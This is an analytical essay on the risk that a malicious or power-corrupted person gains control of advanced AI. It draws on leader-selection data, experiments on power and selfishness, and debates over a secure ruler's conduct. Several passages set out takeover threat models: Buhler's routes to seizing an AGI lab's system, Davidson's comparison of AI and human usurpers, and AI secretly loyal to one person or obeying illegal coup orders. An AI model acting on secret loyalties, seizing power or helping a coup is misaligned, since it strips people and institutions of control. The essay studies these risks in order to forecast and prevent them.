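Althaus and Baumann argue that people with strong dark traits often rise to power, that they have done exceptional harm once there, and that advanced AI could let one of them make such harm permanent. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture particular victims, which is hard to explain by ideology or bad information alone.

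This list includes only leaders famous for the harm they did, though, so it can't establish rates among leaders in general. Althaus and Baumann accept that historians may look harder for malice in rulers who killed millions and may overlook it in rulers who did good. They also accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered more in history than personality has. But they reply that people with dark traits are drawn to those ideologies, and that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's beliefs but did far less harm. The comparison with Khrushchev is useful because it holds ideology roughly constant, but his situation was different from Stalin's. By 1953 the men around Khrushchev had all lived through Stalin's purges and had good reason to prevent another round.

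They would like candidates for very powerful positions to be screened for dark traits with tests that a clever person can't fake. A test that kept out half of the people with a trait, and nobody else, would halve *k*. But real tests make mistakes. If 1% of candidates have the trait and the test is right 90% of the time, it will wrongly flag eleven people for each one it rightly flags. Without such tests, people judge character poorly. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Churchill, who said so, believed he was right about Stalin.

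Choosing rulers by lot would set *k* at 1. Althaus and Baumann note that hereditary monarchy does the same, since an heir is as likely as anyone else to have dark traits. In practice, though, heirs often fight over the throne. Ottoman princes in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries went to war with one another, and the winner usually had his brothers killed.

### How an ill-intentioned person could get control

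Dictators took over states, but someone who wanted to misuse AI could also start from an AI laboratory. *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) lists the conditions for an ill-intentioned person to cause such a catastrophe. First, somebody has to develop AGI. The ill-intentioned person may then run a laboratory that deploys its own AGI, provided that no other AGI immediately overpowers it. That laboratory may have been a serious competitor all along, or it may have stolen the decisive information from the leading laboratory or bought it from a criminal who had stolen it.

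He may instead get control of the leading laboratory's system as a key employee, as an official in a government body that can coerce the laboratory, or as a hacker. Buhler adds cases where the person's intentions aren't bad enough to cause a catastrophe on their own but the AI ends up with worse ones. That could happen through a training error, or because he deliberately built the AI with goals opposite to those of a benevolent one.

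Buhler puts no probabilities on these conditions, but the list shows how a forecaster could. The forecaster would multiply the probabilities of the steps along each path, each given the steps before it, then add the results for all the paths without counting any case twice. The list also shows that careful hiring has limits, because a laboratory can screen its engineers but not the official or the hacker, who don't apply for jobs there.

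The list doesn't quite match catastrophic misuse. It omits someone who simply wants to rule forever, because Buhler is concerned with people who value destruction, punishment or death for its own sake. It also includes training errors, which would count as accidents under the definition of misuse used here because the controller didn't intend the result.

### Founders, officials and usurpers

Founders get their position because investors and early employees decide to back them, not through promotions. That decision sometimes follows only a few meetings, and narcissists tend to make a good first impression that wears off later. Founders also need persistence and a tolerance for risk, which plenty of kind people have. The figure for managers, a *k* of about 3, is the nearest available estimate for founders, and it could be too high or too low. A hired chief executive has been through more promotions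 than a founder but is usually easier for a board to remove.

Rivals have strong reasons to investigate the pasts of candidates for high office, and colleagues have had decades to judge a general's character. This scrutiny should lower *k*. But research that Nai and Toros cite found that disagreeable politicians tend to be more successful, and Nai's earlier work found that candidates rated high in psychopathy attract more votes. Some voters want a leader who frightens people, particularly when they are afraid themselves. The fourteen autocrats all won elections, which is a reason not to treat elections as a reliable filter.

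Someone who seizes power by force has to deceive people who trust him and risk being shot. If he wins, the officers who helped him may try the same thing, and a ruler who refuses to purge them may lose power to someone who will. After several coups in one country, the survivors are likely to be ruthless. The political scientist Jeff Colgan argues that revolutions in particular select for ruthlessness and a taste for risk. Ordinary coups may select for these traits less strongly, since many may just be attempts by officers to protect their budgets or their friends. Kim found no significantly higher risk of genocide under rulers who came to power through coups.

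All three routes can also lead to control by a group, such as a board or a junta. If each of five members independently has a 9.2% chance of having the trait, there is a 38% chance that at least one of them has it. One such member may not matter if the other four can outvote him, but he matters a great deal if he ends up in charge of them.

### People who chose to take over

Davidson recommends looking only at people who would actually seize power. To illustrate how much difference this can make, suppose that willingness to seize power and ruthlessness both follow bell curves, with an invented correlation of 0.4 between them, and that only the most willing 1% of people would seize power. Those people would average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in willingness, and therefore 0.4 × 2.7, or about 1.1, standard deviations above the mean in ruthlessness. That is about the size of the gap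 between Nai and Toros's autocrats and the other candidates.

Davidson applies the same reasoning to AI systems that take over on their own. He expects the average AI to have better values than the average human, but he is much less certain what those values would be. The AIs that seize power could therefore be worse on average than the humans who do. Suppose human badness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, AI badness has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 3, and any human or AI above 2 takes over. The humans who take over then average 2.4, and the AIs that take over average 3.6.

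He then partly corrects this picture, arguing that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on whether he respects rules and other people's freedom, and much less on what he ultimately wants. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that training for obedience had failed, but only moderate evidence that training for good values had failed too. This is another reason he thinks AI takeover is the less bad of the two. The same correction should apply to humans, since a colonel can despise the constitution and still want what is good for his country. But it probably improves the outlook less for humans, because people with dark traits tend to combine contempt for rules with indifference to others.

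Davidson also expects some usurpers to behave better once they are secure, because much of their wrongdoing was a means of getting power. A ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth has less reason to hurt anyone. That would lower the chance of mass death, but a sadist would still want to hurt people, and neither security nor wealth gives the ruler a reason to step down.

### Skill instead of ruthlessness

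Someone could object that AI may allow a different sort of person to take over. An engineer who secretly trains a system to be loyal to him needs access and technical skill, but he doesn't have to confront rivals or persuade soldiers to follow him. If laboratories hire for mathematical ability, and that ability has little to do with cruelty, then *k* for getting access could be close to 1.

This is a good reason not to apply the *k* of past usurpers directly to a forecast about AI. But the engineer still has to decide to use his access, and that decision selects for willingness however he got that access. Making a takeover easier would also make the typical usurper less extreme, while increasing the number of people prepared to try. If a takeover is so hard that only the most willing 0.1% of people would try, those people average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in willingness. If it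 is easy enough for 5% to try, they average 2.1, but there are fifty times as many of them.

Skilled people can also lose control to others. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but they didn't decide where to drop it. In Buhler's list, the official who can coerce the laboratory needs no technical skill.

### What selection does to the estimate

The following table uses the 4.5% figure for psychopathy as *p*. The *k* of 3 comes from the data on managers, and the larger values of *k* are guesses for cases where someone seizes power. The chances of misuse are invented. In the table, a controller with the trait has a 20% chance of causing mass death and a 5% chance of causing extreme suffering, while a controller without it has a 2% chance of causing mass death and no chance of causing extreme suffering.

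| Route to control | k | Share with the trait | Mass death | Extreme suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 1 | 4.5% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Company, elected office or command | 3 | 12% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Seizure of power | 10 | 32% | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| Seizure after a long violent struggle | 30 | 59% | 12.5% | 2.9% |

If someone gains control of powerful AI through an ordinary seizure of power rather than a lottery, the risk of extreme suffering is about seven times as high, while the risk of mass death is less than three times as high. Selection has the largest effect on outcomes that only unusual people want, and much less effect on harm that ordinary people also do when they benefit from it, as nearly all large slaveholders did.

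For permanent rule, personality may matter less than the route itself. Most controllers would probably be reluctant to give up power whether or not they had dark traits. But someone who took control illegally has already shown that he won't wait for other people's consent. A president who once left office on time has given at least some evidence of the opposite, though he gave it when courts and voters could have made him go. (Whether power then changes people is a separate matter.)

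In the row for companies and ordinary office, controllers without the trait account for about two-fifths of the risk of mass death. Some of them would act from conviction. Bertrand Russell went to prison for opposing the First World War, but later suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war over atomic weapons. A controller who sincerely believed that any rival's AI would destroy the world would have a similar reason to stop every rival by any means and never hand over his own system. Ideological fanaticism can lead people to even more extreme acts. A test for dark traits wouldn't identify such a person, and both founding a company and leading a revolution favour people who are very sure they are right.

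## Whether power makes people worse

Selection determines what people are like when they reach power, but power may also change them. In 1887 the historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". He was arguing with Mandell Creighton, a historian of the papacy, who thought people should judge popes and kings less strictly than everyone else.

Holding power may make a person worse, which is what people usually mean when they quote Acton. It may instead only reveal what he was already like, by removing his reasons to hide it, or the struggle to win and keep power may do the damage. History would look much the same in each case, but the forecasts differ. If holding power makes people worse, even a carefully chosen controller will get worse. If power only reveals character, the choice of controller matters most, and his good behaviour while a board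 or a court could punish him is weak evidence of how he will behave once they can't. If the struggle does the damage, a controller with no rivals left should behave better than past rulers did.

### Experiments with real money

Ambitious people seek power, so comparing the powerful with everyone else can't show whether power changed them or they were already different. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning power at random. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) did this with 478 business students in Switzerland. They made 162 of them leaders, and each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide money with followers in the same room.

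By default the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A leader could instead take 50 extra points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders also had the option of taking 150 extra points, which cost the followers 180. A point was worth about 5.6 US cents, so these selfish choices earned a leader an extra $2.80 or $8.40. The experimenters varied power in two ways, by giving leaders one follower or three and by giving them three options or four.

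*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) repeated the design in euros at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table gives the share who made a selfish choice, with figures from a statistical model in the first column and from raw counts in the second.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
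| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Extra options made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but extra followers did so only in the first. Even the effect of options is fragile, since it was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity.

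Both changes altered more than the leader's power. The fourth option gave leaders more choice, but it also tripled what they could gain, which increased the temptation. Extra followers spread the same loss over more people. The smaller selfish choice took 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three, which may have made some leaders feel less guilty. More power usually means more to gain in real life too, so the experiments fit the record of slaveholders and colonisers, but they don't show that power changes anyone's character.

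A second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues comes closer to measuring corruption. They first asked students what a responsible leader should choose, and only 3% named the selfish option. Then 168 leaders made fifteen decisions in three stages. The experimenters gave 72 of them two more followers in the second stage and let them choose the most selfish option in the third. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 81% of those with extra power made a selfish choice at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of the others. Extra power made leaders more likely to break their own standard, though most did so even without it.

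Leaders without extra power didn't become more selfish over the rounds. The model's estimate of their chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage stayed between 13% and 15%. For leaders who gained power, the estimate rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. Most of that increase came when the most selfish option appeared. This looks more like people responding to opportunity than gradually becoming worse, although a laboratory session is far too short to rule out a decline over years.

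### How far a few dollars can be stretched

In the second experiment, extra power multiplied the odds of breaking one's own standard by about 3.7. Multiplying the odds of a massacre by the same number would be a mistake. Most people would call it mean to take $8 from strangers, but few students who do so would kill anyone, even for $8 million. The experiments are evidence that power increases petty selfishness, but they give almost no information about how much it changes the odds of mass death.

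Raising the stakes probably doesn't make people more generous. In a meta-analysis of similar games, Larney and colleagues (2019) found that people gave slightly less as the sums grew. But even the largest sums in such games are trivial compared with control of a country. The leader's power also ends when he collects his money, so he never has to live with his victims, justify himself to them or decide whether to give up his position.

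People may also treat someone who is completely helpless differently from someone who is only weak. Giurge and colleagues cite an experiment by Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) in which people became more selfish as their power over a partner grew, but less selfish when the partner had no power at all. Perhaps some people feel responsible for those who depend on them completely. That would be encouraging, but the partners in such games are usually fellow students, and no such feeling protected the Cherokee from forced removal.

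### Whether power reveals

Bendahan and colleagues had measured the students' honesty with a personality questionnaire weeks earlier. Honest leaders started out less selfish, but extra power worsened their behaviour about as much as it worsened other people's, which suggests that power does more than reveal character. Extra power increased selfishness more than twice as fast among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. Mead (2018) proposes that narcissism explains this link, and that gaining power inflates a sense of entitlement most in people with high testosterone.

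Other researchers have found that character matters more. DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, asked students to write about a time they had felt powerful, then let each take up to ten points from a shared pool. Students who saw being moral as an important part of their identity took about 5.5 points, while the others took about 7.5. *Cheating at the Top* reports that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than power does. According to Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self*, people who feel powerful describe their personalities more consistently across situations, which fits the idea that power frees people to follow their own inclinations.

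Power might restrain some people. *Why Not All the Powerful Abuse?* argues that a sense of power can strengthen self-control, which helps a manager hold back an angry outburst. Self-control might make a ruler less likely to order a massacre in a rage, but it could also help him plan one more patiently. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, notes that under current theories, power could either increase or decrease moral behaviour.

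A serious weakness of much of this research is that participants never received any power. The students in DeCelles and colleagues' study only wrote about having it, a technique called *priming*. Giurge and colleagues object that such tasks hint at what the researchers expect, so participants may play along. Related findings have also failed to replicate. Carney and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 42 people to hold either expansive "power poses" or cramped ones, and reported that the expansive poses increased risk-taking and testosterone. When Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people, the expansive poses made people feel more powerful but didn't change their risk-taking or hormone levels. Other evidence conflicts with the well-known claim that upper-class people behave less ethically. Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) found in large representative surveys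 that people of higher social class donated and volunteered more.

### Power over others and control over oneself

A high position gives people power over others and more control over their own lives. Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues (2018), in *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not*, tried to separate the two in surveys of 793, 445 and 557 people in Poland and the United States. People who reported more power over others also reported more verbal aggression or more willingness to exploit people, while those who reported more control over their own lives reported less.

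The effects were modest. Antisocial scores in the three surveys were 0.28, 0.14 and 0.25 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of power over others. They were 0.20, 0.11 and 0.30 lower for each additional standard deviation of personal control, though the 0.11 could easily be due to chance. In the first survey, personal control correlated with aggression only after Cislak and colleagues held power over others constant. The surveys also can't establish causation, since a bully may have, or claim to have, more power because he is a bully.

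In the third survey, top managers had more power over others and more personal control than ordinary employees, and were only slightly more antisocial, a difference that could be due to chance. A controller of powerful AI would have about as much of both as anyone could. But if personal control is what makes people kinder, he could have all of it without ruling anybody, so this research supports giving power back at least as much as it supports expecting a kind ruler.

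### Whether the struggle corrupts

*Who Cries Wolf, and When?* describes games in which small groups worked together while one member held a privileged position, receiving 80 laboratory dollars each round when the others received 50. Players could pay to make a threat to the group look worse than it was. Privileged players spent more on this, and more still when there was competition for their position. National leaders have often been accused of exaggerating threats too. If such dishonesty comes mainly from fear of losing a position, a ruler who can't lose his position should have less reason for it.

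Herd bases much of his optimism on this idea. In August 2026 he and cousin_it published a debate about how dangerous it would be for powerful AI to obey one person or a few. They exchanged drafts privately and revised them in response to each other for about ten rounds over a month, until both were satisfied with their own statements.

Herd and cousin_it would both rather that nobody built such powerful AI, or that it acted on human morality instead of obeying someone. Herd later remarked that they had mostly been making separate points, his against giving everyone AI capable of taking over the world and cousin_it's against putting an elite in charge. But they still disagreed about how power would affect a single controller. cousin_it expects that such a ruler's morality would drift towards self-aggrandisement, until other people seemed less important or less real to him, and thinks even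 a well-meaning ruler could force his religion or ideology on everybody. Herd thinks that secure power "probably purifies" the person who holds it.

His argument has four premises:

1. Most people wish others more good than ill.
2. Fear and rivalry are the main things that make rulers cruel.
3. Secure power removes both.
4. People improve over long periods in good conditions.

### Testing the premises

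To support the first premise, Herd points out that most people care for children and pets and that few give nothing to charity. He thinks even most psychopaths have more goodwill than ill will. One reader replied that Herd was assuming other people think as he does. In the reader's view, Herd expects a ruler to reflect until his values become coherent, but most people don't care much about coherence. Herd answered that nobody's values need to change, because a ruler who wants people to do well even slightly more than he wants them to suffer only has to tell his AI to improve their lives, and he would give up almost nothing by doing so.

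This answer makes the fourth premise unnecessary. If the ruler needn't improve, the forecast depends on what he was like when he took control. A ruler with goodwill on average could also commit mass murder. Herd accepts that people may bear grudges against particular groups but expects their overall effect to be good. A ruler who wished 99% of humanity well and wanted the other 1% dead (about 80 million people) would have plenty of goodwill on balance.

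The second premise is partly right. Nearly all the genocides and politicides on Harff's list began during or just after an upheaval, when rulers had reason to be afraid. Herd adds that monarchs who lost power often risked torture and death for themselves and their families. But Leopold II had no reason to fear that the Congolese would depose him, and overseers who raped enslaved women weren't defending themselves against rivals. Herd attributes Leopold's abuses in the Congo to greed, which he expects abundance to remove. He also argues that a ruler who isn't a sadist would prefer sexual partners who like him, but how men treated the women they enslaved is a strong reason to doubt that.

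Another reader disputed the third premise, arguing that many people who are already physically safe still worry constantly about what others think of them, and that a dictator might reshape a whole culture to protect his reputation. Herd replied that this worry is much milder than the fear of torture and that the easiest way to win approval is to treat people well. He conceded that a ruler could have his AI make everyone admire him, but thought this needn't be very harmful in itself. That last claim is hard to accept, because people who can't help admiring their ruler have lost the ability to want him gone.

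A ruler must also believe that he is safe. Stalin had defeated every organised faction in his party well before 1937, but he still had some 680,000 people shot in the next two years, partly because he feared traitors in a coming war. A controller might similarly worry that his engineers had sabotaged his AI, or that the AI was only pretending to obey him. If several people controlled rival systems, their fears would be justified, and Herd himself expects that arrangement to make them worse.

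The fourth premise has the least evidence, because nobody has lived for centuries. Herd imagines a ruler who hears people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, asks an honest AI whether they have a point, and slowly improves. A reader objected that comfort breeds complacency and that people usually reflect on their lives because something has gone wrong. He asked what would become of a three-year-old who got everything he asked for and faced only the difficulties he requested, and such a child would probably not grow up wise.

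The same reader raised a problem that more time can't solve. Suppose that each year a ruler has a probability *g* of starting the reflection Herd hopes for, and a probability *b* of first changing himself in a way that means he never will. He might have his AI remove his doubts, for example. The probability that he ever starts to reflect is then

g / (g + b)

If a ruler has a 1% chance each year of starting to improve and no chance of damaging himself irreversibly, he has a 63% chance of starting within a century and is certain to start eventually. If his yearly chance of irreversible damage is also 1%, his chance of ever starting to improve is 50%, however long he lives. If it is 3%, his chance is 25%. Nobody knows either yearly chance, but the argument that a long life will improve a ruler works only if he is much less likely to damage himself irreversibly than to start improving.

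Herd concedes that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, and that no amount of safety would improve some of them. He also accepts that rulers collect flatterers, double down on mistakes and avoid people who raise painful questions, so a controller might commit himself to a bad course early. He grants that the transition could be rough even if the long run is good. He says that the effect of centuries of absolute power is hard to predict and that his conclusions are too uncertain to bet the future on.

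### Were secure rulers gentler?

History offers a partial test of Herd's argument. If fear makes rulers cruel, those with little risk of overthrow should have been gentler than those in constant danger. Until recently, few rulers were very safe. In *Killing Kings*, Eisner (2011) found that about 15% of 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800 were murdered, a rate of roughly 1% a year.

A fair test of whether secure power makes rulers worse needs rulers who were safe for reasons unrelated to their conduct, such as succession rules. Comparing kings who survived with kings who fell would be misleading, because cruelty makes enemies who may overthrow a king. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, studied 961 European monarchs and found that they were more likely to keep their thrones where the eldest son inherited. Researchers could record how many civilians each of these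 monarchs killed or let die, and compare reigns before and after a country adopted that rule.

Rulers' safety has often come with limits on their power. Blaydes and Chaney (2013) found that rulers in western Europe came to stay in power longer than rulers in the Islamic world, and they credit feudal arrangements that forced kings to share power with their nobles. If safer kings turned out gentler, sharing power might be the reason, and a controller of powerful AI would be safe without having to share it.

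Research on modern governments gives some support to both sides. In *State Repression and Political Order* (2007), Christian Davenport reviewed decades of studies and concluded that governments almost always respond to protest and rebellion with repression. That supports Herd, since a ruler nobody dares to challenge has less to repress. But in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2017), Sudduth found that dictators tend to purge powerful colleagues when those colleagues are temporarily too weak to strike back, so safety gives a ruler the opportunity to act on his fear. Similarly, the higher risk of genocide that Kim found under revolutionary rulers lasted well into their reigns, when most of them must have been fairly secure.

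Louis XIV of France had no serious rival at home after 1661. In 1685 he outlawed Protestantism, although Protestants had long since stopped threatening him, and roughly 200,000 of them fled. Single cases prove little, but this one shows that a secure ruler can persecute people out of conviction and vanity.

### Rulers who expect to stay

The economist Mancur Olson argued that secure rulers have a selfish reason to behave better. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he compared a *roving bandit*, who takes everything from a village and moves on, with a *stationary bandit*, who settles down and taxes it. The stationary bandit leaves people enough to live and work on, and protects them from other bandits, because he will tax them again next year.

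A ruler who expects to lose power soon has incentives closer to the roving bandit's. Suppose he can collect 50 a year in taxes for as long as he rules, or seize everything now, including the seed corn, and get 200 but nothing afterwards. If he has a probability *q* of losing power each year, taxation will bring him 50/*q* on average, so seizing everything pays better if *q* is above 25%. If *q* is 5%, taxation brings him 1,000, five times what he would get by seizing everything.

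Clague and colleagues (1996) found that property was safer under autocrats who had ruled for longer, as Olson would predict, but this may be because rulers who respect property last longer. By contrast, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2015) found in *The Dictator Effect* that growth and institutions tended to get worse the longer dictators stayed in office. Their result also counts against the idea that rulers improve with time, although none of the dictators they studied had the security Herd has in mind.

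Olson's stationary bandit keeps his villagers alive because he lives off their work. If AI does all the work, a secure ruler loses nothing when his subjects starve, so even a long horizon gives him no selfish reason to feed them.

### What this does to the estimate

A forecaster who starts from historical rates shouldn't raise her estimate further to account for power corrupting people. The 6% of autocrats who began a genocide or politicide had already spent years in power, so that figure includes whatever power does to people. She should make the adjustment if she starts from the personalities of ordinary people or of candidates who have never held unchecked power. In either case, she should also adjust for the ways a controller's position would differ from a past ruler's, mainly greater security and a much longer reign.

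The effect of a longer reign depends on which explanation is right. Autocrats in the historical sample began genocides or politicides at a rate of about 0.86% a year. The table shows what follows if that rate stays constant, halves every decade as a secure ruler mellows, or rises by half every decade as power corrupts him. The rates of change are invented.

| Yearly risk | After 10 years | After 50 years |
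|---|---|---|
| Halves each decade | 8% | 15% |
| Stays constant | 8% | 35% |
| Rises by half each decade | 8% | 68% |

The dispute hardly affects the forecast for a ruler's first decade in power, but it dominates the forecast for the fifth. Nobody has good evidence on how unchecked rulers change over fifty years, so the range of estimates for a long reign should be very wide. It seems reasonable to lower the estimated risk modestly if a ruler is secure, because fear causes some killing, but the evidence doesn't support lowering it to almost nothing.

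That reduction applies mainly to mass death. The risk of extreme suffering comes largely from sadists, and Herd agrees that safety wouldn't reform them. Safety would also do little to prevent permanent rule, because a ruler who feels perfectly safe may treat people better but has no need to bargain with anyone over when he will leave.

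## How control of AI differs from past power

The rulers and owners in the historical samples needed other people's help, competed for limited wealth, relied on subordinates for information, and eventually died. A controller of powerful AI might face none of these limits. Removing a limit can make one kind of catastrophe more likely and another less likely, so a forecaster has to consider each change separately.

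### Soldiers, officials and workers

*Selectorate theory*, which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith developed with two colleagues, explains how a ruler's dependence on others shapes what he does. It assumes that rulers want to stay in office. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the smallest set of people whose support he needs to stay in office. Either group can be small. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of England in 1199, where 197 barons and the pope chose the successor to Richard I. In Iraq under Saddam Hussein, every adult could vote, but Saddam stayed in power through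 the Republican Guard and his own clan.

The size of a ruler's coalition determines how he spends money. Suppose he has $1 billion and can either share it among his coalition or build a water system worth $500 to every inhabitant. If the coalition has 1,000 members, each would get $1 million, so they will want the cash. If it has 5 million members, each would get only $200, so they will prefer the water system, which also benefits everyone outside the coalition. The two options are worth the same to a coalition of 2 million.

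Small coalitions are also more loyal, because a supporter who helps overthrow the ruler may not get a place in the next coalition. If places go to people at random, his chance of getting one is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, the group from which it is drawn. His chance is 1 in 10,000 for a coalition of 1,000 drawn from 10 million people, but about one half in a democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that leaders who make their countries poor and miserable keep their jobs much longer than those who make them richer.

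Obedient AI could let a controller rule without a coalition of supporters. Selectorate theory would then no longer predict what he would do, because nothing he did for other people would affect whether he stayed in power. He would have no political reason to build a water system, but he would also have no henchmen to pay, and paying them is one of the main reasons autocrats rob their countries. An ordinary autocrat who spends too much on the public risks losing his supporters to a rival who offers them more, while a controller could be as generous as he liked. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that a leader's civic-mindedness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good policy, but it would matter more than anything else for a ruler with no coalition.

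This takes the theory well beyond its evidence. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used a measure of coalition size that has a correlation of 0.9995 with a standard measure of democracy among the most autocratic and most democratic states, and 0.63 among the states in between. The data therefore can't separate the effect of a tiny coalition from the other effects of extreme autocracy, and no state in the data had a coalition of one.

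In the 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could shrink the coalition a leader needs to take and hold power. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI that replaced those soldiers would have whatever loyalties its developers gave it. AI could also replace the officials who might resign and the workers who might strike. Once in power, the leader could also replace the allies who had helped him.

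"AI-Enabled Coups" lists three risk factors. The first is AI staff openly loyal to one leader, who may have formal authority over them. Developers would find it hard to specify in advance which of the leader's orders the AI should refuse, particularly in a constitutional crisis when courts and ministers disagree about the law. The second is AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and the third is exclusive access by a few people to AI much better than everyone else's. All three require AI far more capable than existed when the paper was published, and the first two also require governments or armies to use it widely. Developers could instead build AI that refuses illegal orders more reliably than soldiers do, which would make a coup harder than it is today, but this would not restrain someone whose AI obeys every order.

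Replacing people who could refuse orders with AI matters more for some outcomes than for others. In July 1942, before a German police battalion shot some 1,500 Jews at Józefów in Poland, its commander told the men that the older ones could opt out. According to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), only about a dozen of nearly 500 did so at first. But in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

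One reason for the difference is how many people a ruler needs. Suppose he has ten military units that decide independently whether to obey. If he needs all ten to stay in power and each has a 90% chance of obeying, his chance of success is 35%. If he needs any three for a massacre and each has a 50% chance of obeying, his chance is 95%. Real units watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but the pattern probably holds. Rulers have usually found enough people willing to kill, while many have lost power because too few would defend them. AI that removes the possibility of refusal should therefore greatly increase the probability of permanent rule and moderately increase that of mass death. It should add less to the probability of torture, since past regimes rarely had trouble finding torturers.

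Ordinary workers also restrain rulers. According to *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance* (Bueno De Mesquita and Smith, 2010), a leader can head off a revolution by buying people off with better public services or by restricting the free press and freedom of assembly that help them organise. Governments that depend on oil or foreign aid, which require little work from citizens, are more likely to cut public goods and become more authoritarian. A controller whose AI did all the work would need his citizens even less. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but most Norwegians still do work that the country needs.

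The change would take time. Smith (2023) finds that the direction in which institutions change depends on whether the masses or the elites pose the greater threat to the leader. When both threats are high, the leader has to gamble on which is greater, and institutions become very volatile. A leader who had replaced half his army and half his civil service with AI might be in that position, because his generals and citizens could both see that they would soon be powerless. The risk of mass violence could be higher during this transition than after he was secure.

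### Cheap generosity

Past rulers got rich mostly by taking things from other people. If AI makes its controller rich enough, he could make everybody else rich too and hardly notice the cost. Herd relies on this argument when he expects good outcomes even from rulers who care only slightly about others. A simple version assumes that each extra dollar matters less to the ruler the more he already spends, both on himself and on other people. If he gives other people's prosperity a weight of *w* relative to his own, he maximises

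ln(own spending) + *w* × ln(spending on others)

and gives away a share of *w*/(1 + *w*). A weight of 0.01 means he gives away about 1%. The share doesn't depend on how rich he is, but the amount does. The table assumes that he controls the entire world economy, currently about $110 trillion a year, and divides his gift equally among 8 billion people.

| Size of the economy | Each person's yearly income if he gives 1% | If he gives 0.01% |
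|---|---|---|
| Today's | $140 | $1.40 |
| 100 times today's | $14,000 | $140 |
| 10,000 times today's | $1.4 million | $14,000 |

A ruler who gave away 1% of today's economy would let most people starve, but 1% of an economy 10,000 times larger would make everyone a millionaire. Much therefore depends on how quickly the economy grows after people lose their wages. If it grew by 30% a year, it would take about 18 years to become a hundred times larger. People who lost their wages at the start of that period would need the ruler to give away much more than 1%, or to let them keep what they had.

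The argument also depends on the ruler's own wants being limited. Someone who mainly wants palaces and yachts will soon have enough of them. Someone who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with monuments, or with copies of himself, may value the last galaxy as much as the first. If he values his own use of each galaxy even slightly more than other people's, he will give them nothing. Few people want such things now, but most have never had a reason to consider them.

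Existing generosity gives the argument some support. Governments of rich countries gave about 0.33% of their national income as foreign aid in 2024, which is small but well above zero. In Herd and cousin_it (2026), *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, cousin_it draws a more pessimistic conclusion from similar evidence. He argues that if people were good enough by nature, rich societies wouldn't have so much easily preventable homelessness, and he considers history an upper limit on how good people are. But that limit applies to societies where taxpayers would notice the cost of helping the homeless, and Herd's argument is about what happens when they wouldn't.

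cousin_it's main reply is that competition will absorb any surplus. If several people control rival systems, each can spend unlimited amounts on outdoing the others, and one who spends on ordinary people instead will fall behind. The winners will therefore be those who care least. Herd answers that intense competition should be brief, and that even 1% of a fast-growing economy would leave people better off than they have ever been.

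How much a controller can give away and still compete depends on how much giving slows his growth. Suppose one controller reinvests everything and grows by 30% a year, while a rival gives away 1% of what he would have reinvested and grows by 29.7%. After a century, the first is only 26% richer. If the rival gives away 10% and grows by 27%, the first ends up about ten times as rich. So a controller who gave away a large share would quickly fall behind, but one who gave away a small share might survive for a long time, unless a narrow lead at a critical moment decides the contest. This pressure doesn't apply to a sole controller with a decisive advantage, though it does apply to the struggle that produces him.

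A more serious objection is that cruelty would be just as cheap. Suppose a ruler gives away 1% of his wealth and spends a tenth as much, 0.1%, on dominating people because he enjoys it. If he controlled an economy 10,000 times the size of today's, that 0.1% would be ten times everything the world now produces. A past tyrant who wanted to humiliate people had to pay guards and build prisons, and he ran out of money or victims. Wealth on this scale would remove those limits, so a minor vice could cause suffering with no historical parallel even if most people lived very well.

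The ruler might also direct his generosity to a few favourites or to new creatures of his own design, as cousin_it fears. Americans owned about 26 million horses and mules around the time of the First World War, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced the animals' labour. Few people disliked horses, and the remaining ones often lived better than working horses had, but owners bred fewer of them and sent many to slaughter. People feel much more strongly about other people than about horses, but the comparison shows that affection for a kind of creature doesn't always protect each of its members.

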